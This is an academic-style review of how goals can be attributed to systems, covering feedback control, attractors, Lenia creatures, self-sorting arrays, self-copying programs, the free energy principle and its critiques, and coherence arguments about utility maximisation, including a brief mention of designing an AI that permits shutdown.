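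If the structure of the world causes the agreement, networks with different sensors and training methods should still agree with each other, but not with the control networks. If human selection causes it, agreement should be much weaker with the random sensors than with views that people have chosen and captioned. If shared design or training causes it, networks that share them should agree even when they learned in different worlds. The researchers would need to correct the similarity scores for chance. They would also need to check whether each network's representation determines the hidden variables themselves, since two networks could give inputs the same nearest neighbours and still track different things.

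## Thermostats, artificial creatures and sorting arrays: goals as stable end states

A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without any concept of a room. An observer may therefore be able to identify some of a system's goals from its behaviour, without knowing how it represents the world. One long tradition does this by treating a goal as a stable end state that the system reaches from many starting points and returns to after disturbances.

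### Purpose as negative feedback

The tradition goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Wiener and Bigelow had worked during the war on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that act to reduce the gap between their current state and a goal.

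A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism uses what engineers call negative feedback, because signals from the target correct its course. A clock moves in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. A frog's strike at a fly is a borderline case, because the frog must see the fly beforehand but strikes too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues also separated systems that predict from those that don't. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is about to be.

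If a machine that steers towards a light overcorrects, each swing is larger than the last and the machine misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

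An early objection was that people can search for things that don't exist. A prospector who digs for gold in a hill that contains none clearly has a purpose, but there is no gold to send back signals. The natural reply is that the prospector compares each rock with an idea of gold, much as a thermostat compares the air temperature with its setting. But the purpose then depends on something stored inside the searcher, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had wanted to define purpose without looking inside.

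According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program, mainly in the genes, encodes its endpoint, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that Mayr's account would make the knee reflex goal-directed, and that people recognise goals without seeing such a program. Okasha finds the second objection weak, because how we recognise goal-directedness is a separate matter from what makes a process goal-directed.

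### The marble in the bowl

Nagel and others preferred criteria that an observer can check from outside. The usual ones are:

- **Equifinality.** The system reaches the same end state from different starting points.
- **Plasticity.** It can get there by different routes.
- **Persistence.** It compensates for disturbances along the way.
- **Concerted action.** Several parts of the system work together to bring about the end state.

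Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90%. If that level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

But a marble in a bowl fits this account almost as well, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back if you push it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and reviews attempts to solve it. You could require at least two independent restoring forces, but a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it has two, gravity and magnetism. If you also require the forces to be coordinated, you exclude the regulation of the blood's water content, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to it without coordinating.

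In his last attempt, Nagel required that the balance come from how the system is put together, and not only from the laws of nature. A steam engine's governor, for example, regulates the engine's speed only while the two are connected. But a marble in a bowl stops returning to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl, so its balance also depends on how the system is put together. Bedau concludes that the mistake is trying to define goals without reference to value.

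Okasha questions Mayr and Nagel's assumption that they knew which systems were goal-directed. Both tested their definitions against their own judgements about this, but if people partly project goal-directedness onto nature, there may be no definition that fits all of these judgements.

### Goals as attractors

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, uses the mathematics of dynamical systems to explain all the criteria together. An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances, and its basin is the region from which the system returns. If a goal is an attractor, the system shows equifinality because it reaches the goal from any starting point in the basin, and persistence because it compensates for any disturbance that doesn't push it out of the basin. Heylighen adds that the system must be far from equilibrium, meaning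 it needs a steady flow of energy to stay as it is.

A worked example shows why the mathematics of attractors can't exclude the marble without this addition. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, and an unheated room cools by 0.1 degrees an hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the outside air. A heater warms the room by 1.5 degrees an hour for each degree below a setting of 21. The room settles at 20, where gain and loss are both 1.5 degrees an hour. From any lower temperature T, it approaches 20 at the rate

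dT/dt = −1.6 × (T − 20).

If the air outside gets 10 degrees colder, the room cools by only 0.6 degrees. The same kind of equation describes this apparently purposeful behavior and a marble sliding back to the bottom of a bowl of thick syrup, with the marble's distance from the bottom replacing the room temperature's difference from 20 degrees.

The difference is that the marble needs no energy to stay at the bottom, while the room cools to 5 degrees if the heater runs out of fuel. A bacterium also passes Heylighen's test, since it has to burn food to stay alive. It never comes to rest, so its attractor is a region around the sugar, and moving the sugar moves the attractor.

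An attractor need not be what benefits the organism. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down each day to stay at a constant level of light. Experiments with lamps can show that they track light, but they probably benefit from the movement because it helps them avoid predators.

Heylighen adds the restriction because a ball in a bowl doesn't match what people intuitively regard as goal-directed. The restriction also suits an account of how life began, in which networks of chemical reactions settle into self-maintaining organisations. The free energy principle and the organisational view of biology start from self-maintenance as well. But the restriction still admits systems that few people would say have goals. For example, a pot of water boiling on a gas flame is far from equilibrium, and it returns to 100 degrees whether you add cold water or turn up the gas.

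Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, make the opposite objection, that the restriction excludes too much. They study patterns that hold themselves together in a simulated world with no energy variable, so it is unclear what it would mean for the patterns to be far from equilibrium. They would prefer to drop the restriction and place every system on one scale according to the structure of its attractors and basins, with the ball in the bowl near the bottom and richer systems higher up.

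### Creatures in Lenia

The simulated world is Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. Each cell holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed function of a weighted average of the surrounding values determines how much the cell's value rises or falls. Some patterns, which researchers call creatures, glide across the grid while keeping their shape.

Cool and colleagues hid parts of the grid from four such creatures. Hidden cells don't count towards any average, and the visible cells count for more to compensate. If a quarter of a neighbourhood is hidden, each visible cell gets 4/3 of its usual weight. The researchers placed each creature in the middle of each of ten environments with different hidden regions, and ran it for 2,000 steps from each of 360 starting directions.

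Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from the hidden regions or move along their edges. The most successful, O2u, began to turn before its body touched them because the averages near its edge already included hidden cells. The fourth, S1s, usually died on contact.

To find out why, Cool and colleagues hid a three-by-three block of cells at every point of each creature's body in turn. Disturbing one flank generally made a creature turn toward the other. The sharpest turns came from disturbing spots next to those where a disturbance killed the creature or permanently changed its form, and sharp turns happened only when the creature became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. O2u usually turns in time because the zone where a disturbance causes turning lies in front of its fatal zone, whereas in S1s a disturbance to most of the front is fatal.

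Their explanation is that Lenia's rules are the same in every direction, so a creature is equally stable whichever way it faces. After a disturbance it regains its shape, but nothing restores its old heading. For these particular creatures, the new heading usually leads away from the hidden region, but Cool and colleagues note that nothing guarantees this.

Cool and colleagues chose stable, moving patterns from an existing catalogue, but nobody programmed or bred the creatures to avoid anything. Ascribing a goal to O2u helps somewhat with prediction. Simulating it means updating the whole grid up to 2,000 times, while "it will turn away from the hidden region" gives a rough answer immediately. But Cool and colleagues suggest that the more fundamental goal is to preserve the creature's shape, and that would apply equally to S1s, which doesn't turn away. The map of sensitive spots explains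 why the two behave differently.

The researchers call this behaviour agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown, but their experiment doesn't show that the creatures are responding to unfamiliarity. They tested only one kind of disturbance, so the creatures might turn away from anything that damages them. The researchers also can't yet predict from a set of rules alone whether a creature will turn away, so their proposed scale of goal-directedness still has no formula.

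### Arrays that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unexpected abilities in something much simpler. Their inspiration was a striking fact about tadpoles. If an experimenter scrambles the positions of a tadpole's facial features, they move to the right places as it becomes a frog. Zhang and colleagues modelled this as sorting. Instead of one program that rearranges a list of 100 numbers, each number is a "cell" that follows its own rule:

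- In bubble sort, a cell swaps with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
- In insertion sort, a cell swaps only with its left neighbour, and only once everything to its left is in order.
- In selection sort, a cell tries to swap into a target position, however far away, starting with the far left. If a smaller number is already there, the target moves one place to the right.

They then made up to three cells defective. Some could not start a swap but could still take part in one, while others could not move at all. With defective cells of either kind, the arrays ended up with fewer errors (cells smaller than their left neighbour) than when a central program ran the same algorithms.

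Zhang and colleagues also claim that the arrays show delayed gratification, the ability to move away from a goal temporarily in order to reach it later. They measured order by the share of cells larger than their left neighbour. When that share fell and then rose again, they subtracted the fall from the rise and divided by the fall, so a fall of 4 points followed by a rise of 5 scores 0.25. For bubble sort, the average score rose from 0.24 with no defective cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. They take the increases in bubble and insertion sort as evidence that the arrays backtrack in response to obstacles and not just at random.

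Bubble sort's rule undermines this. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, and cells swap only if they are in the wrong order, so every swap reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the whole array by exactly one, with or without defective cells. By that measure, bubble sort never backtracks. It seems to backtrack only because Zhang and colleagues count just the neighbouring pairs. In the list 2 4 1 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Swapping 4 and 1 gives 2 1 4 3, which has only one neighbouring pair in order, although the total number of wrongly ordered pairs has fallen from three to two. Defects do change the score, but not by making cells take a detour.

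Bubble sort can't move numbers past an immovable cell, because its cells swap only with their neighbours. The cells on each side therefore sort separately, and the largest number from the left side and the smallest from the right end up next to the defective cell. This usually makes two errors, one on each side. A defective cell at position p avoids an error on its left only if it is larger than every number there, which has a probability of 1/p. Averaged over 100 positions, this probability is about 0.05. The right side is the same, so the expected number of errors is 2 × 0.95, or 1.90. The same reasoning gives 3.67 errors for two randomly placed defective cells and 5.35 for three. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37.

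In selection sort, cells can jump over a defective one, so the rest of the array can sort itself around each defect. This leaves about one error per defect. The measured averages were 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 errors for one, two and three defects. The algorithm that gets around immovable obstacles is therefore also the one whose backtracking showed no clear trend. Ascribing the goal of sorting lets us predict that the arrays will end up mostly in order, but the rules let us predict both that and how many errors each defect causes.

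Clustering, unlike sorting, was not built into the rules. When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed different algorithms, cells with the same algorithm tended to cluster partway through the sort, although no cell could detect another's algorithm. With bubble and selection sort, the share of neighbours of the same type peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control in which both types followed identical rules. The likely cause, which Zhang and colleagues also suggest, is that the algorithms work at different speeds. Selection sort needs about 1,100 swaps to finish and bubble sort about 2,450, so the faster cells arrive together. To justify calling clustering a goal, someone would have to show that the clusters re-form after being scattered.

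Zhang and colleagues accept that everything in the arrays follows from the rules. They argue that it is still worth looking for goals, because people who always assume the least possible agency will miss abilities they could have used, while those who assume too much will waste effort. That is a good reason to run such experiments, and also to check the simple explanation from the rules before concluding that an array solves problems.

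### Programs that copy themselves

People chose the end state of the sorting arrays. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked in *Computational Life* whether self-copying programs would appear if nobody wrote one or rewarded copying. Tierra, an earlier simulation of evolving programs, had started with a self-copying program written by hand.

The experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Of the 256 possible values of a byte, 10 are instructions, such as moving one of two pointers, adding one, looping, or copying a byte from one pointer's position to the other's. The computer repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result, and separates the halves again. Programs and data share the same bytes, so a program can overwrite itself and its partner. A program that copies itself over the one joined after it leaves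 two copies of itself in the soup.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran this 1,000 times, and self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of the runs. Takeover is easy to detect, because a soup full of copies compresses to a much smaller file than random bytes do. Random mutations weren't necessary, and the researchers concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

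A later study from the same Google team (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) changes this by introducing a way to detect individual self-copying programs in *BFF* before they spread. The method runs a program next to random bytes five times in a row, on several separate tapes, and checks whether most of the program's bytes survive. This is close to a test of equifinality, since the program has to produce the same result whatever random bytes it is paired with.

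| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copier, on average |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes the two pointers more likely to start exactly one program apart. So the interacting soup is better at producing self-copiers than the simplest random generation, but worse than random generation with slightly better values. Copy instructions and self-copying programs short enough to form by chance helped most, and both were built in from the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a self-copier arise in SUBLEQ, a minimal language in which the shortest known hand-written ones are much longer.

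Interaction affects whether self-copying programs spread once they appear. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from combining copied pieces into longer ones beyond a set limit, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. The soup has a fixed number of places, so a program that overwrites its partners with copies of itself becomes more common. This is natural selection, though no one scored the programs or stated an objective, and it starts with the first program that can copy itself.

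The takeover can be predicted from the fact that the program copies itself, since 17 doublings turn one program into 131,072. Saying that the program's goal is to make copies of itself also predicts the takeover easily and accurately, but the prediction doesn't require a goal. The program does nothing to protect its ability to copy. If a mutation destroys its copy instruction, it can't repair itself, though an intact neighbour will probably overwrite it before long. The stable end state is a property of the whole soup, and no single program maintains it.

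## Self-maintaining systems: the free energy principle and its critics

Unlike the self-copying programs, a bacterium has to keep itself intact by repairing its membrane, pumping out waste and swimming towards food. The neuroscientist Karl Friston argues that anything that persists with a boundary around it will look as if it infers the causes of its sensations and acts to stay in the states it expects. He calls this the free energy principle. If he is right, anything that persists in this way has something like beliefs and goals.

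In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) describe the principle as almost tautological. They ask what must be true of a thing's behaviour given that it exists, not what it must do to exist. They compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which by itself cannot be refuted by any experiment. Only a specific model of a specific organism makes predictions that can fail.

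### From a boundary to beliefs

The derivation starts with a system that changes partly by fixed rules and partly through random noise. Friston and colleagues sort its variables into four groups:

- Internal states, such as the chemistry inside a bacterium.
- External states, such as the sugar in the water around it.
- Sensory states, which external states influence directly but internal states do not.
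- Active states, which internal states influence directly but external states do not.

For a single cell, the sensory states might be the membrane and the active states the protein filaments beneath it. Together they form a Markov blanket, meaning that the internal and external states are independent given the blanket's states. This is the mediation condition from the theory of natural latents, with the blanket as the mediator.

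The free energy principle also uses the system's steady-state distribution, which gives the probability of each possible state and does not change over time. The surprise of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability. A body temperature of 37 degrees has low surprise because it is common in living people, while 42 degrees has high surprise. The system's average motion has two parts. One moves it towards less surprising states, as a marble rolls down the side of a bowl, and the other, called the solenoidal flow, moves it among equally surprising states.

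The argument gets to inference by pairing internal states with external ones. For each blanket state, there is an average internal state and an average external state. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) shows that you can work out the average external state from the average internal state if blanket states with the same average internal state always have the same average external state. You can then treat each internal state as a belief about the outside, centred on the matching average external state.

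Free energy is the surprise of the internal and blanket states plus a measure of how far this belief is from the correct distribution given the blanket. That distance can't be negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Statisticians use free energy because calculating surprise directly would mean summing over every possible external cause. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, for a given blanket state, the average internal state minimises free energy, so it is also the best estimate a statistician could make. Average active states minimise free energy for given sensory states, which makes them look like a controller that steers the system back to a set point. Da Costa and colleagues interpret the steady state as the agent's preferences or goal.

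### A system of three variables

Da Costa and colleagues give an example with one external state η, one blanket state b and one internal state μ, each of which averages zero in the long run. The simplest dynamics with their steady state are:

dη/dt = −(η + b/2) + noise

db/dt = −(b + η/2 + μ/2) + noise

dμ/dt = −(μ + b/2) + noise

Neither η nor μ appears in the other's equation. When b is 2, both average −1. In general, both average −b/2, so the average internal state always equals the average external one.

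In nats (about 1.44 bits each), the surprise of b and μ together is b²/2 + (μ + b/2)², plus a constant. The free energy adds another (μ + b/2)², the distance between the belief and the correct distribution. For a given b, both are lowest when μ = −b/2, and the equation for μ pushes it towards that value. So μ behaves like a continually corrected estimate of something that isn't directly observed.

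The match holds only between averages. At any one moment, the correlation between μ and η is one third. Knowing b reduces the variance of η from 0.75 to 0.5, while knowing μ reduces it only to 0.67, so the blanket predicts the outside better than the inside does. The equations also stay the same if you swap η and μ, so it is equally correct to describe the outside as inferring the inside. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to call μ, rather than η, the agent.

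### Errors in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined Friston's 2013 derivation step by step and found that he and his colleagues had treated two definitions of a Markov blanket as equivalent. One requires that internal and external states never influence each other directly, and the other requires that they be independent given the blanket's current state. Neither implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, four variables influence each other only in the permitted ways, yet the internal and external states still have a correlation of 0.15 given the sensory and active states. This happens because both depend on the blanket's past values, which can't be fully inferred from its present ones.

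The 2013 derivation also relied on a lemma stating that the internal state alone determines a belief and that the system's motion reduces the free energy of that belief. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems for which no such belief exists. Even when one exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. Friston had shown that the distance between the two has a slope of zero and concluded that the distance itself was zero, but the slope can be zero at any distance.

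Later versions avoid these counterexamples by replacing the actual internal state with the most likely one given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues reply that this value depends only on the blanket (in the example above, it is −b/2), so it is unclear in what sense the internal state encodes anything. They don't conclude that the general idea is hopeless, and their criticisms don't affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy.

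Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) conceded in their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, that early versions had omitted the condition that the independence must result from the pattern of direct influences. They also argued that the size of the distance doesn't matter if it is the same everywhere, because the slopes of free energy and surprise are then equal and the system moves in the same way. That defends the description of the motion, but a constant distance above zero still means the belief is wrong. They also admitted that nothing guarantees a constant distance, and that the interpretation as inference holds only on average.

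### How many systems qualify

Adding a condition to a theorem is harmless if most systems of interest meet it. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked whether linear systems with weak influences between their parts do. They found that an exact Markov blanket appears only for special combinations of these influences, though the departure from an exact blanket can be small. If the internal and external states both respond to one sensory and one active state with strength 0.1, their formula gives a remaining correlation of only about 0.005. The correlation is thirty times larger in the counterexample from Biehl and colleagues, where the strengths are two thirds.

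A second requirement, which restricts the solenoidal flow, excludes more systems because it holds only if each part influences its neighbour as strongly as the neighbour influences it. Organisms and their surroundings rarely influence each other equally, and Aguilera and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may be essential to how organisms take in matter and energy.

Their most serious objection concerns systems that do qualify. The derivation needs the average motion at a given blanket state to match the motion of the average, and these are different quantities. In the three-variable system, the average motion of μ when b is 2 is zero, because μ is on average already at −1. But if b falls to 1, the average of μ moves to −0.5, and the slope of free energy at the average gives no information about that change. They think the weaker claim that systems minimise free energy only on average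 doesn't help much. Organisms in a population may on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, but we can infer little from that about what one of them will do next.

*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) acknowledges the ambiguity about averages but argues that the critics misread how surprise and free energy relate. Other defenders changed the definition of the blanket. In the 2022 version, the internal and external histories must be independent given the blanket's entire history and the starting state. This independence follows directly from the pattern of influences, so the new definition avoids the problem of traces from the past. It also changes which systems qualify. The three-variable example has a blanket at each moment but not over histories, because b responds to the sum of η and μ. A record of b's movements therefore reveals something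 about that sum, and given that record, knowing either η or μ tells you about the other.

Defenders have also narrowed the claim. The 2022 version applies straightforwardly only to systems whose internal states and active states each outnumber their sensory states. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) interpret only certain kinds of system as making inferences. They attribute apparent agency only to "strange" systems, which can be described as inferring their own actions.

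The steady-state version is no better supported in nonlinear systems. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) studied two standard models in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* and found that sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket. In one model, systems further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. This is awkward for a theory of life, since organisms stay alive only by remaining far from equilibrium.

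### Chemical spots that divide

The most direct test so far is *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026), which simulates two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. One of them forms round spots that grow, split in two, compete for the other chemical and die.

Pearson compared the concentration in the core of each spot with that in a ring just outside it, using about 96,000 observations of individual spots. The two concentrations shared 0.075 nats of information. If the flow of chemicals across the edge were a Markov blanket, taking it into account would have reduced the shared information to zero, but it rose to 0.130 nats. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so knowing the flow makes each side more informative about the other. Taking into account the concentrations at the edge instead lowered the shared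 information only to 0.061 nats.

A thicker boundary did make the inside of a spot nearly independent of the outside. When Pearson took into account a band about as wide as the spot's radius, the inside and the region beyond the band shared at most 0.005 nats of information. But a thinner band had the same effect on empty patches of the surface, so the independence results from diffusion and doesn't distinguish a spot from its surroundings.

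Pearson also calculated a free energy for the spots, which rose before each division and fell afterwards. A simple measure of how much a spot's shape differed from the average followed almost the same curve. One can calculate such a free energy whether or not a system infers anything, so the curve is not evidence of inference. The experiment doesn't refute the version based on histories, because it compares the two sides at a single moment and its equations contain no noise.

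### Statistical boundaries and physical ones

The empty patches also illustrate a philosophical objection. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for finding which variables in a model matter for inferring a given one. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) calls these "Pearl blankets" and distinguishes them from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their environments. Pearl blankets have good empirical support but can't settle philosophical questions about where a mind ends, which Friston blankets could do only with strong extra assumptions. The paper argues that the literature conflates the two, so that the success of the statistical tool seems to support claims about physical boundaries.

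Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but replace the sharp division with a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real features of the world. This seems sensible, and it resembles Dennett's view that a pattern is real if describing it saves enough work. But researchers then have to show for each system that the description saves enough work, beyond showing that the system has a blanket.

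*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines an object's type by the statistics of its blanket's history, so the type depends on the object's environment. That is acceptable in a method for finding useful objects in data, but it makes the blanket less like a skin that an organism carries from place to place.

### Systems that make their own parts

Biologists and philosophers who favour the organisational view think that Friston is right to start with self-maintenance, but that his criterion for it is too weak. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that pendulums, power grids and candles may all have steady-state distributions. They raise the same objection to defining goals as attractors.

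On this view, a cell is distinctive because it makes the parts that keep it going. Its enzymes wear out, and it replaces them using other enzymes, which also wear out. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, but it can't make a new wick. If the cell stops working, its parts soon disappear, so in a sense things can go well or badly for the cell itself. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps this process running, whereas a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees benefits only the people in the room.

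López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness and agency, which people often conflate. In their account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the parts that constrain its own processes, and goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable. It is an agent only if it also anticipates possible futures and adjusts its interactions with its environment accordingly. Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, places the most basic agent at a slightly earlier stage, in a protocell whose repeated interactions with its environment keep it alive.

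This account explains why some outcomes matter to a system, which a steady-state distribution can't do. But it ties goals closely to survival, and organisms also do things that kill them. A Pacific salmon, for example, swims upstream to spawn and then dies. One could reply that spawning preserves the salmon's organisation in the next generation, but then the system that maintains itself is the lineage, not the individual fish.

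### The information a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, offer a way to measure part of what the organisational view describes. They ask how much of its information about the environment a system needs to keep existing. To test this, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, let both continue over time, and see whether the system can still keep its entropy low. They define semantic information as the smallest amount of information that would have kept the system as viable as it actually was.

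Suppose an animal remembers which of four places has food and which of two birds sang that morning. It has 2 bits about the food and 1 bit about the birds. Scrambling its memory of the birds makes no difference to its survival, so that bit doesn't count. If the animal can visit only one place before it starves, both bits about the food count. If it can visit two neighboring places, it only needs to know which of two neighboring pairs has the food, so only 1 bit counts.

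A marble at the bottom of a bowl needs no information about its surroundings to stay there, so it scores zero on this measure. The measure therefore excludes many of the trivial cases that are a problem for the other accounts. However, the score depends on the time allowed and on where one draws the line between the system and its environment.

### A thermostat set to 21 degrees

The heater in the earlier example was set to 21 degrees, but the room settled at 20. If we read the goal from the steady state, as Da Costa and colleagues do, the goal is 20 degrees. When the weather turns 10 degrees colder, the goal becomes 19.4, even though the heater is still set to 21. The same problem arises wherever the target comes from. Friston and colleagues note that a designer can specify a desired steady state and build a system that approaches it. But the steady state the system reaches can differ from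 the designer's target, and we can't tell by how much from the steady state alone.

On the organisational view, the thermostat has no goal of its own. The target belongs to the person who set the dial, and the same would be true of a far more capable machine that did nothing to produce or maintain itself. This claim is about whose goal it is, so it doesn't imply that the machine is any less effective at reaching the target. López-Díaz and Gershenson also don't treat the origin of a goal as sufficient to distinguish every organism from every machine.

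Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure leads to a similar conclusion, at least in the short term. Scrambling the thermometer's reading makes the room too hot or too cold but leaves the thermostat intact, so the thermostat's information about the room has no value for its own survival. Over several years, though, the owner will probably throw out a thermostat that doesn't work, so an accurate reading does help it last. A target set from outside can thus become a condition of the machine's survival.

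None of these accounts identifies where the machine stores its target. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores them. Turning the heater's dial from 21 to 23 makes the room settle at 21.9 degrees instead of 20, which identifies the dial as the part that holds the target, whoever set it.

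## A trader who cannot be exploited: whether coherence produces goals

The thermostat has a target because an engineer gave it one. Nobody installs goals in an evolved organism or a trained neural network, so if these systems have goals, something else must have produced them. According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, pressure against waste is enough to produce goals, because an agent without consistent goals wastes resources, and evolution, competition or training will tend to remove it.

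### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap to something it prefers. The trader starts with A and $100. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The trader accepts every offer and ends up with A and $97. After 33 rounds of these three trades, the trader has A and $1.

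Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. The trader's strategy is also dominated, meaning that an alternative, in this case refusing every trade, is better in some way the trader cares about and worse in none. The coherence argument is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, and will therefore act as if they maximise expected utility.

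People who make this argument often cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It is about choices between lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it uses four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
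- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery the agent prefers. One such function gives the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A (otherwise C), then B has a utility of 0.7. A fair coin toss between B and C has an expected utility of 0.35, so the agent would prefer a 40% chance of A (otherwise C), which has an expected utility of 0.4.

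The theorem doesn't mention exploitation. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the results people cite and found none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Some restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does deal with dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

### Any behaviour maximises something

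Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that maximising expected utility may not restrict behaviour at all. For any policy, we can define a utility function that awards one point whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes for the history so far. The policy earns every available point, so it maximises this function. By this standard, a robot that twitches at random is a perfect maximiser, and so is the trader who goes in circles. The research group AI Impacts replied to Shah with the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger. The passenger doesn't mind, presumably because the trip was worth the fare.

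The money pump is therefore a problem only for agents that care about what they end up with. Defenders of the argument reply that training can produce such agents, because a training process that scores systems by their results will give low scores to those that waste resources going in circles. That is a good reason to expect some AI systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how people train them, which the theorem doesn't cover.

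Shah's utility function is also useless for prediction, because it only restates the policy. A utility function over outcomes can predict many choices from far fewer numbers. For example, 100 possible outcomes form 4,950 pairs, and 100 numbers are enough to predict the choice in every pair. This ranking of outcomes would pass Dennett's test for a real pattern, but the restated policy would not.

### Preferences with gaps

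Thornley attacks the completeness condition. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference with the dollar added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Karni and Vierø quote von Neumann and Morgenstern's own remark that it might be more realistic to allow for such cases.

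A dealer can try to exploit the gap. You start with the egg and a dollar, swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but together they cost you a dollar. Thornley's solution is never to accept anything worse than an option you have already turned down. After the first swap, you would keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and dollar you gave up. This rule never makes you act against your preferences, as long as your strict preferences are transitive, you know which offers are coming, and you can reason backwards from them.

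In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that a similar rule works under uncertainty. The agent considers whole plans and never follows one that was worse than another available plan. Petersen also asks whether such an agent gradually comes to behave as if it had no gaps in its preferences. For example, after swapping the egg and dollar for the album, you would refuse the egg alone, as someone who preferred the album would.

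Petersen's reply uses a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have chosen the water. One reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the mule still loses this gap in its preferences, just at the very first choice, and behaves consistently from then on. For agents that encounter options they had never thought of, Petersen proves a limit on how many gaps can close, based on the number of options the agent can't rank against each other.

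The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design an AI system that lets people switch it off. That design would fail if the gaps closed by themselves.

### Markets and committees

Wentworth came to this subject by asking what utility function a financial market maximises. Markets are very hard to exploit, so by the coherence argument they should have one. In the AXRP interview, he explained why even an ideal market may not have one. Suppose a market's traders together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then exchange Apple shares for Google shares can depend on how they reached those holdings.

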